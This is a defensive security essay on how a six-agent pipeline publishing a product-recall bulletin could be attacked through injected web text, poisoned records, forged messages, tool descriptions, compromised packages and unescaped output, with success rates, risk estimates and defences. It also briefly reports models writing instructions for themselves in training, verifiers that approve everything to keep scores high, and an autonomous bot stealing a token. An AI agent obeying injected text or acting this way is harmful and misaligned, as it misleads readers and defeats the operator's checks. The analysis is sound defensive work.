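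The paper calls prompt injection the most effective attack, but the other three attacks had higher success rates. It also reports 1,080 attack runs on 20 tasks, but 20 tasks, four attacks, three versions of each attack and three models would make 720 runs. Thirty tasks would make 1,080 and would also match the 90 runs without an attack.

Its main conclusion is that attack success depends on the pipeline's structure and that a better model makes little difference, because success rates varied more between attacks than between models. But each attack defined success differently, which partly explains the gaps between attacks. The sample of three models is also small, and the tests of false search results covered earlier found rates from 0% to 31.4% depending on the model. The low recovery rates are better evidence that adding reviewers alone doesn't fix a pipeline.

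Paul and Nandy's system is closer to the bulletin. Its six agents read company filings, analyse them, check them against regulations and write up the results. The researchers listed 14 routes for an attack and tried 50 payloads on each, rewriting the ones that failed in early rounds. They also tested four defences:

- signed messages with a record of where each came from
- a filter at every boundary between agents
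- tool permissions limited to each agent's role
- a monitor for unusual communication between agents

| Type of attack | Success with prompt rules only | With the best single defence | With all four | Equivalent in the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input (3 routes) | 19% | 8.4%, filter | 3.8% | None |
| Tool output (4 routes) | 43% | 9.5%, filter | 4.6% | Fetched pages |
| Messages between agents (4 routes) | 31% | 2.8%, signed messages | 1.2% | Records and drafts |
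| Manipulating the coordinating agent (3 routes) | 28% | 4.5%, monitor | 3.4% | Mostly none, because the scheduler fixes the order |

Removing user input eliminates the three least successful attack routes, which raises the average success rate from about 31% across all 14 routes to 34.5% across the remaining 11. Poisoned documents, the route most like a fetched web page, had the highest success rate, at 48%.

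These rates are probably too high for a current system, because Paul and Nandy tested three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest rate among them for each route. But they tested the defences against a fixed set of payloads, and note that an attacker who adapts could do better.

Some of the defence figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives 4.2% as the overall success rate with all four defences, but the average of its own category figures, weighted by the number of routes, is 3.2%. The result for signed messages is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy write that signing blocks three of the four routes between agents. The fourth, which floods an agent with so much text that it loses track of its instructions, worked 28% of the time. Even if signing blocked the other three completely, the average across the four would be 28 ÷ 4 = 7%, well above the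 reported 2.8%. Attacks through tool output still succeeded 43% of the time with signing, because a misled agent's signature is still genuine.

The filter looks more useful for the bulletin, although it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. At 20 recalls a day, one filter would hold back a genuine recall about every other day, so somebody would have to review the messages it flagged.

### The chance of reaching publication

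To estimate its own risk, an operator needs to know how often false text gets past each agent. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes a way to test agents one at a time. Each test uses a threat snapshot, which captures an agent at the moment it calls its model. The snapshot contains the model's full input, the place where the attacker's text is inserted, and a rule for scoring the output from 0 to 1. Because the model keeps no state between calls, the tester doesn't need to run the rest of the system.

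One example has a research agent that reads the web and writes reports, and a trading agent that buys and sells based on them. A designer might hope that the trading agent is safe because it never reads the web. One snapshot tests whether a web page can make the research agent put a chosen piece of text in its report. Another tests whether text in a report can make the trading agent place an order. If both attacks work, an attacker can chain them. The example is illustrative, with no measured results, and it assumes that an attacker who can get one piece of text into the report can get any text in.

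Suppose similar tests on the bulletin showed that a fraudulent link gets past the Extractor 20% of the time, the Analyst 50%, the Writer 50% and the Checker 30%. These rates are invented. The Publisher posts whatever the Checker approves, so the share of encounters that end in publication is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5%

With 7.3 encounters a year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that at least one link is published in a year is

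1 − e^(−7.3 × 0.015) ≈ 10%

This multiplication is correct only if each agent's rate is measured on cases that got past the previous agents. An operator who tests the Checker on randomly chosen bad drafts might find that it approves 30% of them. But in practice, the bad drafts that reach the Checker have already got past the Writer. If the Checker runs on the same model and reads the same tainted records, it will probably miss the same problems. If it approves 90% of these drafts, 4.5% of encounters reach publication, and the yearly chance rises to about 28%.

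Bazinska and colleagues suggest combining snapshots by taking the lowest score in the chain. For the bulletin, that is the Extractor's 20%, which gives a yearly chance of about 77%. They call the lowest score a lower bound on the overall risk, because an attacker may have other routes. But it is an upper bound for one attempt along this route, since a link can't reach readers more often than it gets past the Extractor. The chance per attempt would be 20% if every link that got past the Extractor also got past the later agents. It is probably between 1.5% and 20%, and closer to 20% the more the agents have in common.

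False facts pass through a pipeline far more easily than injected instructions, because agents can pass them on while doing what the operator asked. If each of four agents in a pipeline passed on a forged notice 90% of the time, about 66% of forged notices (0.9^4) would reach readers.

A single chain also leaves out some routes. For example, a bad record already in the store doesn't have to get past the Extractor again. An attack graph, which is a diagram of all the routes to a given harm, would show this route. But the chain is enough to compare improvements. Cutting the Checker's rate from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the risk as much as cutting the Extractor's from 0.2 to 0.067, and may be much easier.

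### What makes a check independent

A check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the agent it checks. The bulletin's Checker does badly by this standard, since it can't catch any mistake already in the records.

Giving the Checker another source of evidence would probably help most. Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of arranging agents. In two, the evidence reached the final decision by a single path. In the third, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent a copy there directly. When messages went wrong, the third arrangement completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% for the others. Almost all of this advantage came from cases where the fault was in the final hand-off of evidence, which did not affect the direct copy. The extra path did not help when the same fault reached every path.

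A false web page is a fault of that kind, because a forged notice would look just as genuine to a Checker with its own copy of the page. To catch the forgery, the extra path would have to lead to the regulator's database or another source that the forger can't write to.

In an older study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each system produce subtle errors. Performance fell by 23.7% when agents worked in a line, 10.5% when they all talked to each other as equals, and 5.5% in a hierarchy. This seems to conflict with the newer study by Zhou and colleagues, in which the hierarchy was one of the two arrangements that almost always failed.

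The two studies use the word differently. In the older one, the agent at the top saw several versions of an answer from agents working on the same task, so it could notice when one was wrong. In the newer one, a supervisor received evidence from a single worker. The results are consistent if the advantage comes from having a second version to compare. The bulletin's agents work in a line with only one version to work from, an arrangement that did badly in both studies.

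Huang and colleagues also found that reviewing agents, combined with instructions for every agent to challenge the others, recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. This seems to conflict with the 22% at best in the ten-agent pipeline. The likely reason is that a reviewer can often find a faulty line of code or arithmetic by working through it, but can't tell from a well-written record whether a pushchair's brakes fail. The study by Huang and colleagues is also older and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

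The text a checker reads also affects how well it works. Wang asked models to check their own work, either in the same session, with the injected text still in front of them, or in a separate session without it. Same-session checks ranged from cutting contaminated output by 45% to increasing it by 14%. Separate-session checks cut it by 20–79%, with a median of 36.5%. If a fresh session reduced the Checker's approval rate for bad drafts by the same 36.5%, from 0.9 to 0.57, the bulletin's yearly risk would fall from 28% to about 19%.

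Running the Checker on a different model is easy to arrange and removes mistakes peculiar to one model, but even a better model can't use evidence it never receives. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, switching to the arrangement with the extra path rescued 19.3–27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued only 0.2–4.5%.

A checker can also lose its independence over time. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a verifier that always accepts another agent's output because this keeps the success rate high, and one that accepts an invented result because earlier results were good. An operator who rewarded the Checker for bulletins that go out on time could cause the same problem. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also mention testing a system by deliberately introducing failures. The bulletin's operator could do this once a week by adding a few forged notices to the Collector's output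 in a test run that publishes nothing. Because the forgeries pass through every agent in order, the test would measure the rates that belong in the chain calculation.

### Forged messages, protocols and rogue agents

An attacker who can only write a web page could do everything described so far. Several threats on OWASP's list require more access, as do three of the four attacks on the ten-agent pipeline. Those three used fake verdicts from the reviewers, false signals from the planner, or replacement agents.

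To forge a message between the bulletin's agents, an attacker needs write access to wherever the agents exchange their work. If that is a shared folder, anyone who can write to it can add a record that never appeared on any page. An outsider would first have to steal a key, break into the operator's systems or compromise a supplier. Signing messages is worthwhile against an attacker with this access. Bappy and colleagues point out that many frameworks identify an agent only by its place in the workflow, so anything that responds from that place is accepted as the real agent.

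Outsiders without access to the channel can still imitate a message. A web page can include text that looks like the end of the page followed by a note from the operator's software. Paul and Nandy tested a version in which one agent's output mimicked system messages, and it worked 34% of the time. Signatures on the real messages wouldn't stop the Extractor from misreading such a page. It helps if ordinary software builds the records and accepts only the expected fields, so that nothing an agent writes can pass for a system message.

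Attacks can also enter through the protocols that agents use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for messages between agents. OWASP recommends strong authentication, encryption to stop anyone from altering messages in transit, and checks on everything the protocol carries, including tool descriptions. The descriptions matter because the model reads them as part of its prompt. In Paul and Nandy's tests, instructions hidden in them worked 42% of the time. The company that supplies a tool can add such instructions to its description, which a page author can't edit.

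A rogue agent acts maliciously outside normal monitoring, because someone built it that way or took it over. OWASP notes that no cryptographic method can yet prove that a language model is behaving as intended. It suggests hosting agents in a controlled environment, regularly testing them with attacks, and monitoring their inputs and outputs. To install a rogue agent in the bulletin's pipeline, someone would need access to the operator's systems or a supplier's.

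But an outsider can sometimes get a similar result by planting text that an agent reads on every run. In the *AgentWorm* tests, attacks that reached an agent's own instruction file survived five restarts in every trial, and the agents never removed them. The bulletin's agents should therefore have no permission to change their own prompts or the Writer's style guide. The Analyst must still write to the store, so memory poisoning remains possible.

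The bulletin's agents only pass work forwards, so a self-copying attack would have to travel in a loop to spread through them. The copy could return through the store, or the Publisher could post it and the Collector could fetch it from another site that had republished the bulletin. The bulletin's operator can block the second route by having the Collector skip any page that cites the bulletin as its source. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reviews known prompt-injection incidents, many of them researchers' demonstrations, and finds that attacks have involved more stages over time. Of the twelve incidents it dates to 2024, five persisted after the first attack and three spread to other parts of a system.

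## Tools, credentials, suppliers and spending

An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can do anything its tools and keys allow. Besides putting a false entry in the recall bulletin or leaving one out, it can email every subscriber or delete the store of past recalls.

### Whose authority the agent uses

A misled agent that acts with its own privileges is a confused deputy. In OWASP's definition, a user with lower privileges than the agent tricks it into doing something the user couldn't do. For example, if an agent can query a database and doesn't check the user's input and credentials, an attacker can make it run queries the attacker has no permission to run.

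The bulletin has no user, but the definition still applies if the author of a web page is treated as the user. Someone who posts on a forum has no privileges in the pipeline, so if their post leads the Publisher to send an email, they have used the operator's authority. They also gain more than most users could, because they go from no access to everything the agent can do. An employee who tricks a company chatbot might already be able to read some files and gain access only to the rest.

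The Cloud Security Alliance points out that attackers can use an agent's legitimate access without bypassing authentication. In the bulletin, the mailing service receives a valid key and sends the email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf it is acting. The bulletin's agents always act on behalf of the operator, even when the email contains a fraudster's message, so it is more useful to check the action itself. Ordinary software can confirm that the Publisher sends one email a day and that the email's text matches the approved draft.

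A page may mislead an agent that never read it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of an entry in OWASP's agentic Top 10, describes a low-privilege agent relaying valid-looking instructions to a high-privilege one. The Extractor has no tools, but it passes its output to the Analyst, which can write to the store.

### More power than the task needs

Excessive agency means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. In the bulletin, the Collector would have too many functions if its web fetcher could also fill in forms and upload files. The Publisher would have too many permissions if its mailing key could export the subscriber list as well as send to it. The Publisher also emails thousands of people without human approval, but the pipeline is meant to work that way, so the operator can cut functions and permissions further than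 autonomy.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends removing any tool an agent doesn't need, and any unnecessary functions from the tools that remain. One of its examples is a tool for reading one user's documents that connects through an account with access to everybody's. Something similar could easily happen to the Checker. It only needs to read the store, but an engineer in a hurry might give it the Analyst's account, which can also write to it. A misled Checker could then change the records it is supposed to compare with the draft.

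These limits also help when agents exceed their instructions with no attacker involved. Willison relays a 2026 report that OpenAI caught models in training adding instructions for themselves to summaries of their earlier work.

Dave Hayes of FusionAuth argues in a ReversingLabs article that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. A database rejects every delete command from a read-only account, even if text on a web page led the model to send it. In the same article, Larry Maccherone of Lumenize argues against limiting agents' power, because a system needs agency to repair itself and restricting it leaves the system less capable and less secure. That might be true of a system that fixes its own software, but the bulletin's most likely repair is adapting to a regulator's redesigned website, which doesn't require permission to delete old records.

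Letting an agent run code can undo most of these restrictions. Suppose an engineer lets the Extractor write and run a short script for each new page layout. A hostile page can now influence the script as well as the record, and the script runs with whatever access the machine gives it. The script can read any keys kept in a settings file and, if the machine has an internet connection, send them to the attacker. The operator's list of tools may still show none for the Extractor. OWASP (2025) cites AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, as a case where this kind of design led to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs their own code on someone else's machine.

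OWASP recommends restricting code generation, running scripts in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the system) and having a person review any script with elevated privileges. No reviewer is available at 05:00, so a script that needs elevated privileges would have to fail. A simpler solution is for engineers to write the parsing scripts with a model's help during the day, test them, and install them as ordinary code.

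### Keys that work at any hour

OWASP publishes a separate Top 10 for non-human identities. Okta (2025), which sells identity software, lists its categories, including overprivileged identities, long-lived secrets, reuse of the same identity, and improper offboarding, where an organisation stops using an account but forgets to close it.

An attack on the Internet Archive shows how much damage one old access token can do. According to Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*, the token was exposed in a code repository for 22 months before attackers used it to take 7 terabytes of data. The data included long-lived credentials for Zendesk, a customer-support service, which the attackers used to gain further access.

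If the bulletin takes less than an hour to produce, its keys only need to work for one hour a day. The operator could have a separate service issue new keys at 05:00 that expire at 06:00, so that anyone who finds one in a log at noon can't use it. Short-lived keys don't protect against hidden instructions, because a Publisher misled at 05:40 still has a valid key. The operator also needs to keep each key's permissions narrow to guard against misuse.

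NHIMG, a site about non-human identities, warns that an agent with a shared service account can give an attacker a direct path to broad access. If all six of the bulletin's agents used one account, a flaw in the software around the Extractor could expose the mailing list. After an incident, the operator might see from the logs that the account had deleted 400 records, but not which agent did it. NHIMG recommends giving each agent its own time-limited identity. The operator can then cancel one agent's stolen key without stopping the other five.

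None of the agents needs to see its own key. When the model calls a tool, ordinary software can add the key to the request. If the key is in the prompt, a hidden instruction could make the agent repeat it or save it to the store. PointGuard AI warns about agents caching credentials that later sessions misuse. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to assume that hidden context is discoverable and to treat nothing in it as a secret.

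### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, offers a simple test for whether an agent could give away private data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three dangerous properties:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

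An attacker can easily exploit an agent with all three by telling it to find the data and send it to them. Almost any web access counts as external communication, because a request can carry information in its URL. If the Collector requests a page on the attacker's site using a URL that ends with a subscriber's email address, the attacker can read that email address in the site's log.

GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site, had all three properties in one tool. It could read public problem reports that an attacker might have filed, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. OWASP's 2025 post lists this exploit as a supply-chain vulnerability. But in Willison's account nobody tampered with the server, so the exploit is a better example of excessive agency.

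Willison doesn't trust products that claim to detect most injections, because catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If a filter caught 95% of independent attempts, an attacker who tried once a day for 30 days would have a 79% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^30). Real attempts are less independent than this assumes, but the estimate shows why he prefers to remove one of the three properties.

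Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in the same session, without resetting its context window, shouldn't run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable means of validation. The rule covers more than the trifecta because [C] includes changing state, so deleting the store would count even if no data left the system.

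A publishing pipeline needs [A] and [C] because it has to read other people's pages and change a public website to produce the bulletin, so [B] is the only property it can give up. Meta does the same in its example of a research assistant that browses the web, running the browser in a sandbox with no saved login sessions and limiting the assistant's access to private information.

The table applies the rule to each of the bulletin's agents. All six have [A] because they work on text that came from strangers' pages.

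| Agent | [B] Sensitive access | [C] Outside effect | Properties | What the operator can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Key to the news service | Requests to any web address | All three if the model can see the key | The key, by letting the fetching software add it |
| Extractor | None | None | [A] | Nothing |
| Analyst | The store | Changes to the store | All three | Permission to delete or overwrite records |
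| Writer | None | None | [A] | Nothing |
| Checker | The store, read-only | None directly, but its approval releases the draft | [A] and [B], arguably all three | Access to records that the draft doesn't use |
| Publisher | Website token, feed key and mailing list | Web page, feed entry and email | All three | Permission to read the list or change other web pages |

[A] applies to the later agents as well as to the Collector and the Extractor, because the draft carries some of the attacker's text to them. Meta counts properties per session, and each later agent can start a new session. That clears earlier text from the model's context, but the draft brings some of the attacker's text back in. If an operator doesn't count that text as untrusted and gives [A] only to the Collector and the Extractor, the Publisher appears to satisfy the rule without any change to its keys.

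The Publisher is fairly easy to fix by giving it a key that can send to the list but not read it. A misled Publisher could still email a fraudulent link to everyone, but the attacker wouldn't get the addresses, and so couldn't write to subscribers again after the operator had cancelled the key. An agent could still use the published text to leak anything else it had read.

The Analyst is harder to fix. The store contains mostly public information, but it is a sensitive system because future bulletins depend on it. Even without permission to delete records, the Analyst could add false ones, so it would keep all three properties. Validation by software would only partly help, because a forged recall can pass a format check. The operator could let ordinary software merge records with the same maker and model number, and give the Analyst only the unclear cases. That would leave fewer chances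 to mislead the Analyst, but it would still break the rule when handling those cases.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first and then permanently switch off communication before opening internal systems. The bulletin can't do this because communication is its last step. Meta admits that the rule doesn't fit some uses well, including background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, and the bulletin is one of those uses.

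A pipeline that gives up [B] completely can still do harm. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of [A] and [C] as safe, because an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm without any private data. A false recall notice is one such harm. Meta acknowledges in its post that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or lower-consequence results of injection, such as misinformation. Treating misinformation as lower-consequence might suit an email assistant, but not a recall bulletin. Removing [B] protects the keys and the subscribers' addresses but does very little for the bulletin's accuracy.

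### Suppliers

Anyone attacking through a web page has to get past the Extractor, but a supplier's code is already running before the Collector fetches its first page. Microsoft's summary of OWASP's agentic Top 10 defines supply-chain vulnerabilities as compromised or tampered third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries or update channels. Update channels matter a lot to a pipeline that updates itself, because an update can make a safe component dangerous overnight.

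The bulletin depends on models, which can change whenever the provider updates them, on software packages, and possibly on tool servers and prompt files. Package code has all the permissions of the account that runs it. A tool server can change its tools or their descriptions after the operator has approved them. A prompt file, such as a style guide from a shared library, contains no code for a security scanner to flag, but one added sentence could change every bulletin.

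In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a package that lets software call models from different providers. The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Integrity360 reports that in late February an autonomous AI bot exploited a badly configured workflow at Trivy and stole a privileged access token. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials. LiteLLM's automated build process ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran the compromised one, which stole LiteLLM's publishing token.

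On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says they were available for about three hours before PyPI quarantined the package. LiteLLM gets roughly 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 425,000 every three hours at a steady rate, although some of those would have been older versions. Three days later, attackers compromised two releases of another package, Telnyx. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links both cases to the campaign that began with Trivy.

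LiteLLM would be a convenient choice for the bulletin because all six agents call a model. Suppose the pipeline installed the newest version at the start of each run. If the malicious versions had appeared at a random time of day and stayed up for three hours, a daily run would have had a 3 ÷ 24 = 12.5% chance of installing one. An hourly run would almost certainly have installed one. Somebody installing the package by hand might have seen a warning or noticed something odd, but a scheduled run installs the newest version without anyone looking at it.

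Automatic updates also help an attack spread from one project to the next. LiteLLM's build process, itself an automated run with an important key, installed a compromised tool without anyone choosing to. Each stolen publishing key can let the attackers compromise another package, which other automated runs then install.

The usual protection is to pin every package, which means specifying its exact version. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes LiteLLM's statement that customers using its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were not affected because that image pins its packages. Pinning a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, is safer still because it reveals whether an attacker has replaced the file without changing its version number.

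Pinning also delays security fixes. A reasonable compromise would be to wait a week before installing routine updates and have a staff member approve urgent ones. A week's wait would easily have avoided both versions of LiteLLM, though it wouldn't help against malicious code that went undiscovered for a month.

Giving each agent its own key offers little protection against a malicious package if all six agents run under the same account on one machine, because the package could read all six keys. The operator would have to run the agents in separate containers, each holding only its own key. The Publisher's container could be the simplest, with no model package if ordinary software does the posting.

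### Spending without an attacking user

An attacker can also cost the operator money without stealing anything. According to Invicti, OWASP rewrote its 2026 entry on unbounded consumption around cost asymmetry, where attackers trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Publishing an enormous web page costs almost nothing, but if the model provider charges $2 per million input tokens, a million-token page costs the bulletin's operator $2 to read. That is the same as 200 ordinary pages of 5,000 tokens each, so one such page would double the Extractor's reading bill every morning until someone removed it from the source list.

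Retries can multiply costs even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the web fetcher tries a failing page three times, the Collector calls the fetcher up to three times, and the scheduler starts a failed run up to three times. Together, these limits allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. Costs can also multiply when agents delegate the same work to several others or keep retrieving new data with no natural end, according to Prompt Security, a security vendor. If the Collector could start a helper for each of five links on a page, and each helper could do the same, then starting from 200 pages, the third level of helpers alone would fetch 25,000 more. The bulletin avoids this growth because only the scheduler can start an agent.

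The Writer and the Checker can still get stuck in a redrafting loop. Suppose a regulator dates a recall to 3 March, the manufacturer dates it to 5 March, and the Analyst passes on both records. Whichever date the Writer uses, the Checker may reject the draft because it contradicts the other record.

To estimate the cost, suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million, and that the two agents together read 50,000 tokens and write 5,000 in each round. These prices are only illustrative. One round costs

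0.05 × $2 + 0.005 × $10 = $0.15

and 100 rounds cost $15.

This assumes that every round starts afresh. In practice, the software may add each round's output to the next round's input, so that the Writer can see its earlier drafts and the Checker's objections. The second round then reads 55,000 tokens, the third reads 60,000, and so on. Round k reads an extra 5,000 × (k − 1) tokens, which cost $0.01 × (k − 1). Over n rounds, the extra cost is

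$0.01 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = $0.005 × n × (n − 1)

and the total is

$0.15 × n + $0.005 × n × (n − 1)

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds, because the model rereads everything from earlier rounds each time.

| Rounds | Cost if each round starts afresh | Cost if earlier output is added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.45 | $0.48 |
| 10 | $1.50 | $1.95 |
| 31 | $4.65 | $9.30 |
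| 100 | $15.00 | $64.50 |
| 240 | $36.00 | $322.80 |

At 31 rounds, rereading old text costs as much as everything else combined. If each round takes a minute, a loop that runs from 05:10 until staff stop it at 09:10 reaches 240 rounds. Subscribers have also had no bulletin, which is a bigger problem than the bill.

The formula also gives the number of rounds that a budget allows. With $5, the agents can complete 20 rounds, which cost $4.90. With $20 they can complete 50, so four times the money buys only two and a half times the rounds. Both budgets are larger than this task needs. If the Checker still objects after three rounds, the problem is probably in the records, and another draft won't fix it. A limit of three rounds would keep the cost to 48 cents.

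That figure only holds if the rounds stay the same size, and a crafted page could make them much longer, so the operator also needs a limit in tokens or dollars. tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026) recommends checking the budget before every tool call and before starting any sub-agent, and aborting the run if it exceeds the budget. A limit that only logs a warning won't stop the run, especially when nobody is reading the log. The operator should also set a spending limit on each agent's model key to cap the losses if someone steals it.

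Aborting the whole run would let an attacker stop the bulletin by publishing one enormous page. A separate limit for each page avoids this. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, no page costs more than 4 cents to read, and 200 pages cost at most $8. The software can set aside longer pages for staff and continue with the rest. It can do the same with a recall that the Writer and the Checker can't agree on.

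The maker of a recalled product could still pad its own notice past the length limit to keep it out of the bulletin. If an official notice is too long, the software should alert a staff member that morning instead of leaving it in a queue.

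## Publishing without review

The recall bulletin becomes public within minutes of the Checker's approval, and any faults in it then affect people outside the operator's systems. Readers open the bulletin in browsers and mail programs, other organisations' software collects the feed, and manufacturers find their products named in the bulletin.

### Content that runs in a reader's browser

Suppose the fraudster's forum post contains a short piece of web code. The Extractor copies it into the remedy field, the Analyst and the Writer keep it in their outputs, and the Publisher pastes the finished text into a web page. A reader's browser doesn't distinguish the fraudster's code from the operator's, so it runs both. The fraudster's code can rewrite the page or show a false login form. If a logged-in staff member opens the page, the code may be able to change other parts of the site with that person's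 permissions.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines this weakness as insufficient checking and cleaning of a model's output before it passes to other components. This weakness is separate from inaccuracy, because an entry can describe a recall correctly and still contain a script.

Two products had this flaw in 2026. PointGuard AI's *LLM Output Triggers Stored XSS in Discourse (CVE-2026-27740)* describes it in a popular discussion platform. WPScan's *BetterDocs < 4.5.5* (2026) describes it in a WordPress plugin that stored AI-written summaries without cleaning them. A malicious summary ran in the browser of anyone who viewed the page, including administrators. Attackers could reach the plugin's summariser directly because anonymous visitors could use it. The bulletin offers no such access, but it also stores and displays what a model wrote, so a hostile web page could have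 the same effect.

Feeds can carry scripts too. In a case that involved no language model, a site built with the publishing software Ech0 copied users' text into its feed without sanitizing it, so any scripts in that text could run in vulnerable feed readers (CVE Reports, 2026, *GHSA-3V85-FQVH-7RXF*).

Most mail programs don't run scripts, so links and images are the larger danger in the emailed bulletin. In *ChatGPhish*, researchers at the security firm Permiso added text to ordinary web pages and asked ChatGPT to summarise them. The replies contained a normal summary followed by a fake security alert with a working link, and nothing showed the reader that the alert came from the page. Images loaded automatically, and each one sent the attacker's server the reader's network address, browser type and the time of the answer. In another version the image was a QR code, which the reader would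 scan with a phone, bypassing the link checks on the desktop computer.

Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026 and published it on 29 May. The Register reproduced it the same day, according to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026).

A ChatGPT summary reaches only the person who asked for it, but the bulletin would send the same fake alert to the whole mailing list, from an address that subscribers' spam filters already accept. An image in the email would let the attacker see when subscribers opened the email, but not which ones, because they would all receive the same image address.

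The main defence against scripts is escaping, which replaces the characters that begin a piece of code with harmless equivalents, so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. OWASP advises developers to match the encoding to the destination, and the bulletin goes to a website, feed readers and inboxes. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, which limits where a browser may load scripts and other material from. The policy protects the website, but it doesn't apply when the text is read in a feed reader or an inbox.

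Escaping doesn't remove a fraudulent link if the email template makes every web address clickable. A simpler approach is to let the models write only plain text. The template can then add one link per entry from the operator's list of official sites, and load no outside images.

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, although its scope grew to include programs that automatically fetch whatever the output refers to. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that other risks had become more urgent and that output handling had not become safe. It is still one of the first things to fix for the bulletin, because the remedies have been known to web developers for years and work even if the model is fooled.

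### Private text in a public bulletin

The bulletin could also expose hidden context, which is material meant only for the models. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* lists the operator's instructions, retrieved policy documents and tool descriptions as hidden context. In the bulletin's pipeline, it also includes the style guide and the rules for recognising duplicates.

The Writer could reveal some of this without any attack. It might begin a draft by explaining that it left out two recalls because only a forum mentioned them. The Checker compares product details with records, so it may approve that sentence, and the bulletin would then publish one of its filtering rules.

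The severity of a leak depends on what it reveals. SecureFlag rates exposure from informational to critical, with embedded credentials at the critical end. Invicti describes exposure as an amplifier of other risks. Leaking an instruction to use short sentences is harmless, but if the leaked rule is that the Analyst treats any notice with the same maker and model number as a repeat, the heater's maker would learn how to keep the regulator's warning out of the bulletin.

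The pipeline also handles text that is confidential for other reasons. The paid news service presumably limits how much of its articles the operator may reprint, and a forum post about an accident may name an injured child.

Ordinary software can catch some leaks by blocking any draft that shares, say, eight consecutive words with the prompts or with a paid article. The operator can also put a random string in each prompt and block any draft containing it. Neither check catches a paraphrase. Personal names are easier to keep out, since none of a record's seven fields needs one, but the Extractor may still copy a name into the hazard description.

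### False statements about real products

A false entry can harm the company it names as well as the readers who rely on it. If the bulletin reports the forged pushchair recall, shops may stop selling the pushchair and parents may throw theirs away. In many countries a false factual claim that damages a company's reputation can be defamatory, and the operator can't expect a court to treat the Writer as the publisher.

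"The maker has recalled this pushchair" is a much stronger claim than "A forum user reports a brake fault", but the Writer is likely to produce the first because its records contain only recalls. The second wording might not protect the operator legally, but it would give readers a reason to check. Treating forum posts only as leads avoids the problem.

### Other organisations' agents

Suppose a chain of shops has an agent that reads the bulletin's feed every morning and removes recalled products from sale. Like the bulletin's Extractor, that agent reads outside pages, and the bulletin is one of them.

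An attacker could use the bulletin to pass on instructions. *Prompt injection via RSS* (2026) describes this risk for security teams whose AI tools summarise feeds of software warnings. Text hidden in a feed entry might lead such a tool to invent a summary or suppress a genuine alert. In the shop's case, hidden text could make the agent ignore the other recalls in that day's feed.

False facts are more likely than instructions to get that far. The shop's agent could remove the rival's pushchair from sale, and it might trust the bulletin more than it would the original forum post.

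The operator can make the feed safer for these agents by publishing fixed fields with strict limits, such as a model number of at most 30 characters, instead of free text.

### Using the bulletin to test an attack

An attacker who changes a page can learn from the next bulletin whether the change got through, how the Writer worded it and, if the bulletin prints the Analyst's labels, how the Analyst classified the record.

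This is a slow way to learn. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average. That takes about eight minutes against a chatbot that answers in ten seconds. It takes 50 days against the bulletin with one page, or five days with ten pages carrying different versions.

| | Chatbot | Bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one attempt | Seconds | One day |
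| Result of a failed attempt | A refusal or an unhelpful answer | Usually no visible result |
| Who sees a successful attempt | The attacker | Every reader |
| Traces for the operator | An account or session with a series of odd prompts | Rejected records, and pages on other people's sites |

The attacker also learns less from a failed attempt than from a chatbot's refusal, which often indicates what triggered it. When an entry is missing from the bulletin, the attacker can't easily tell whether the Collector skipped the page, the Extractor ignored the text, or the Checker rejected the entry.

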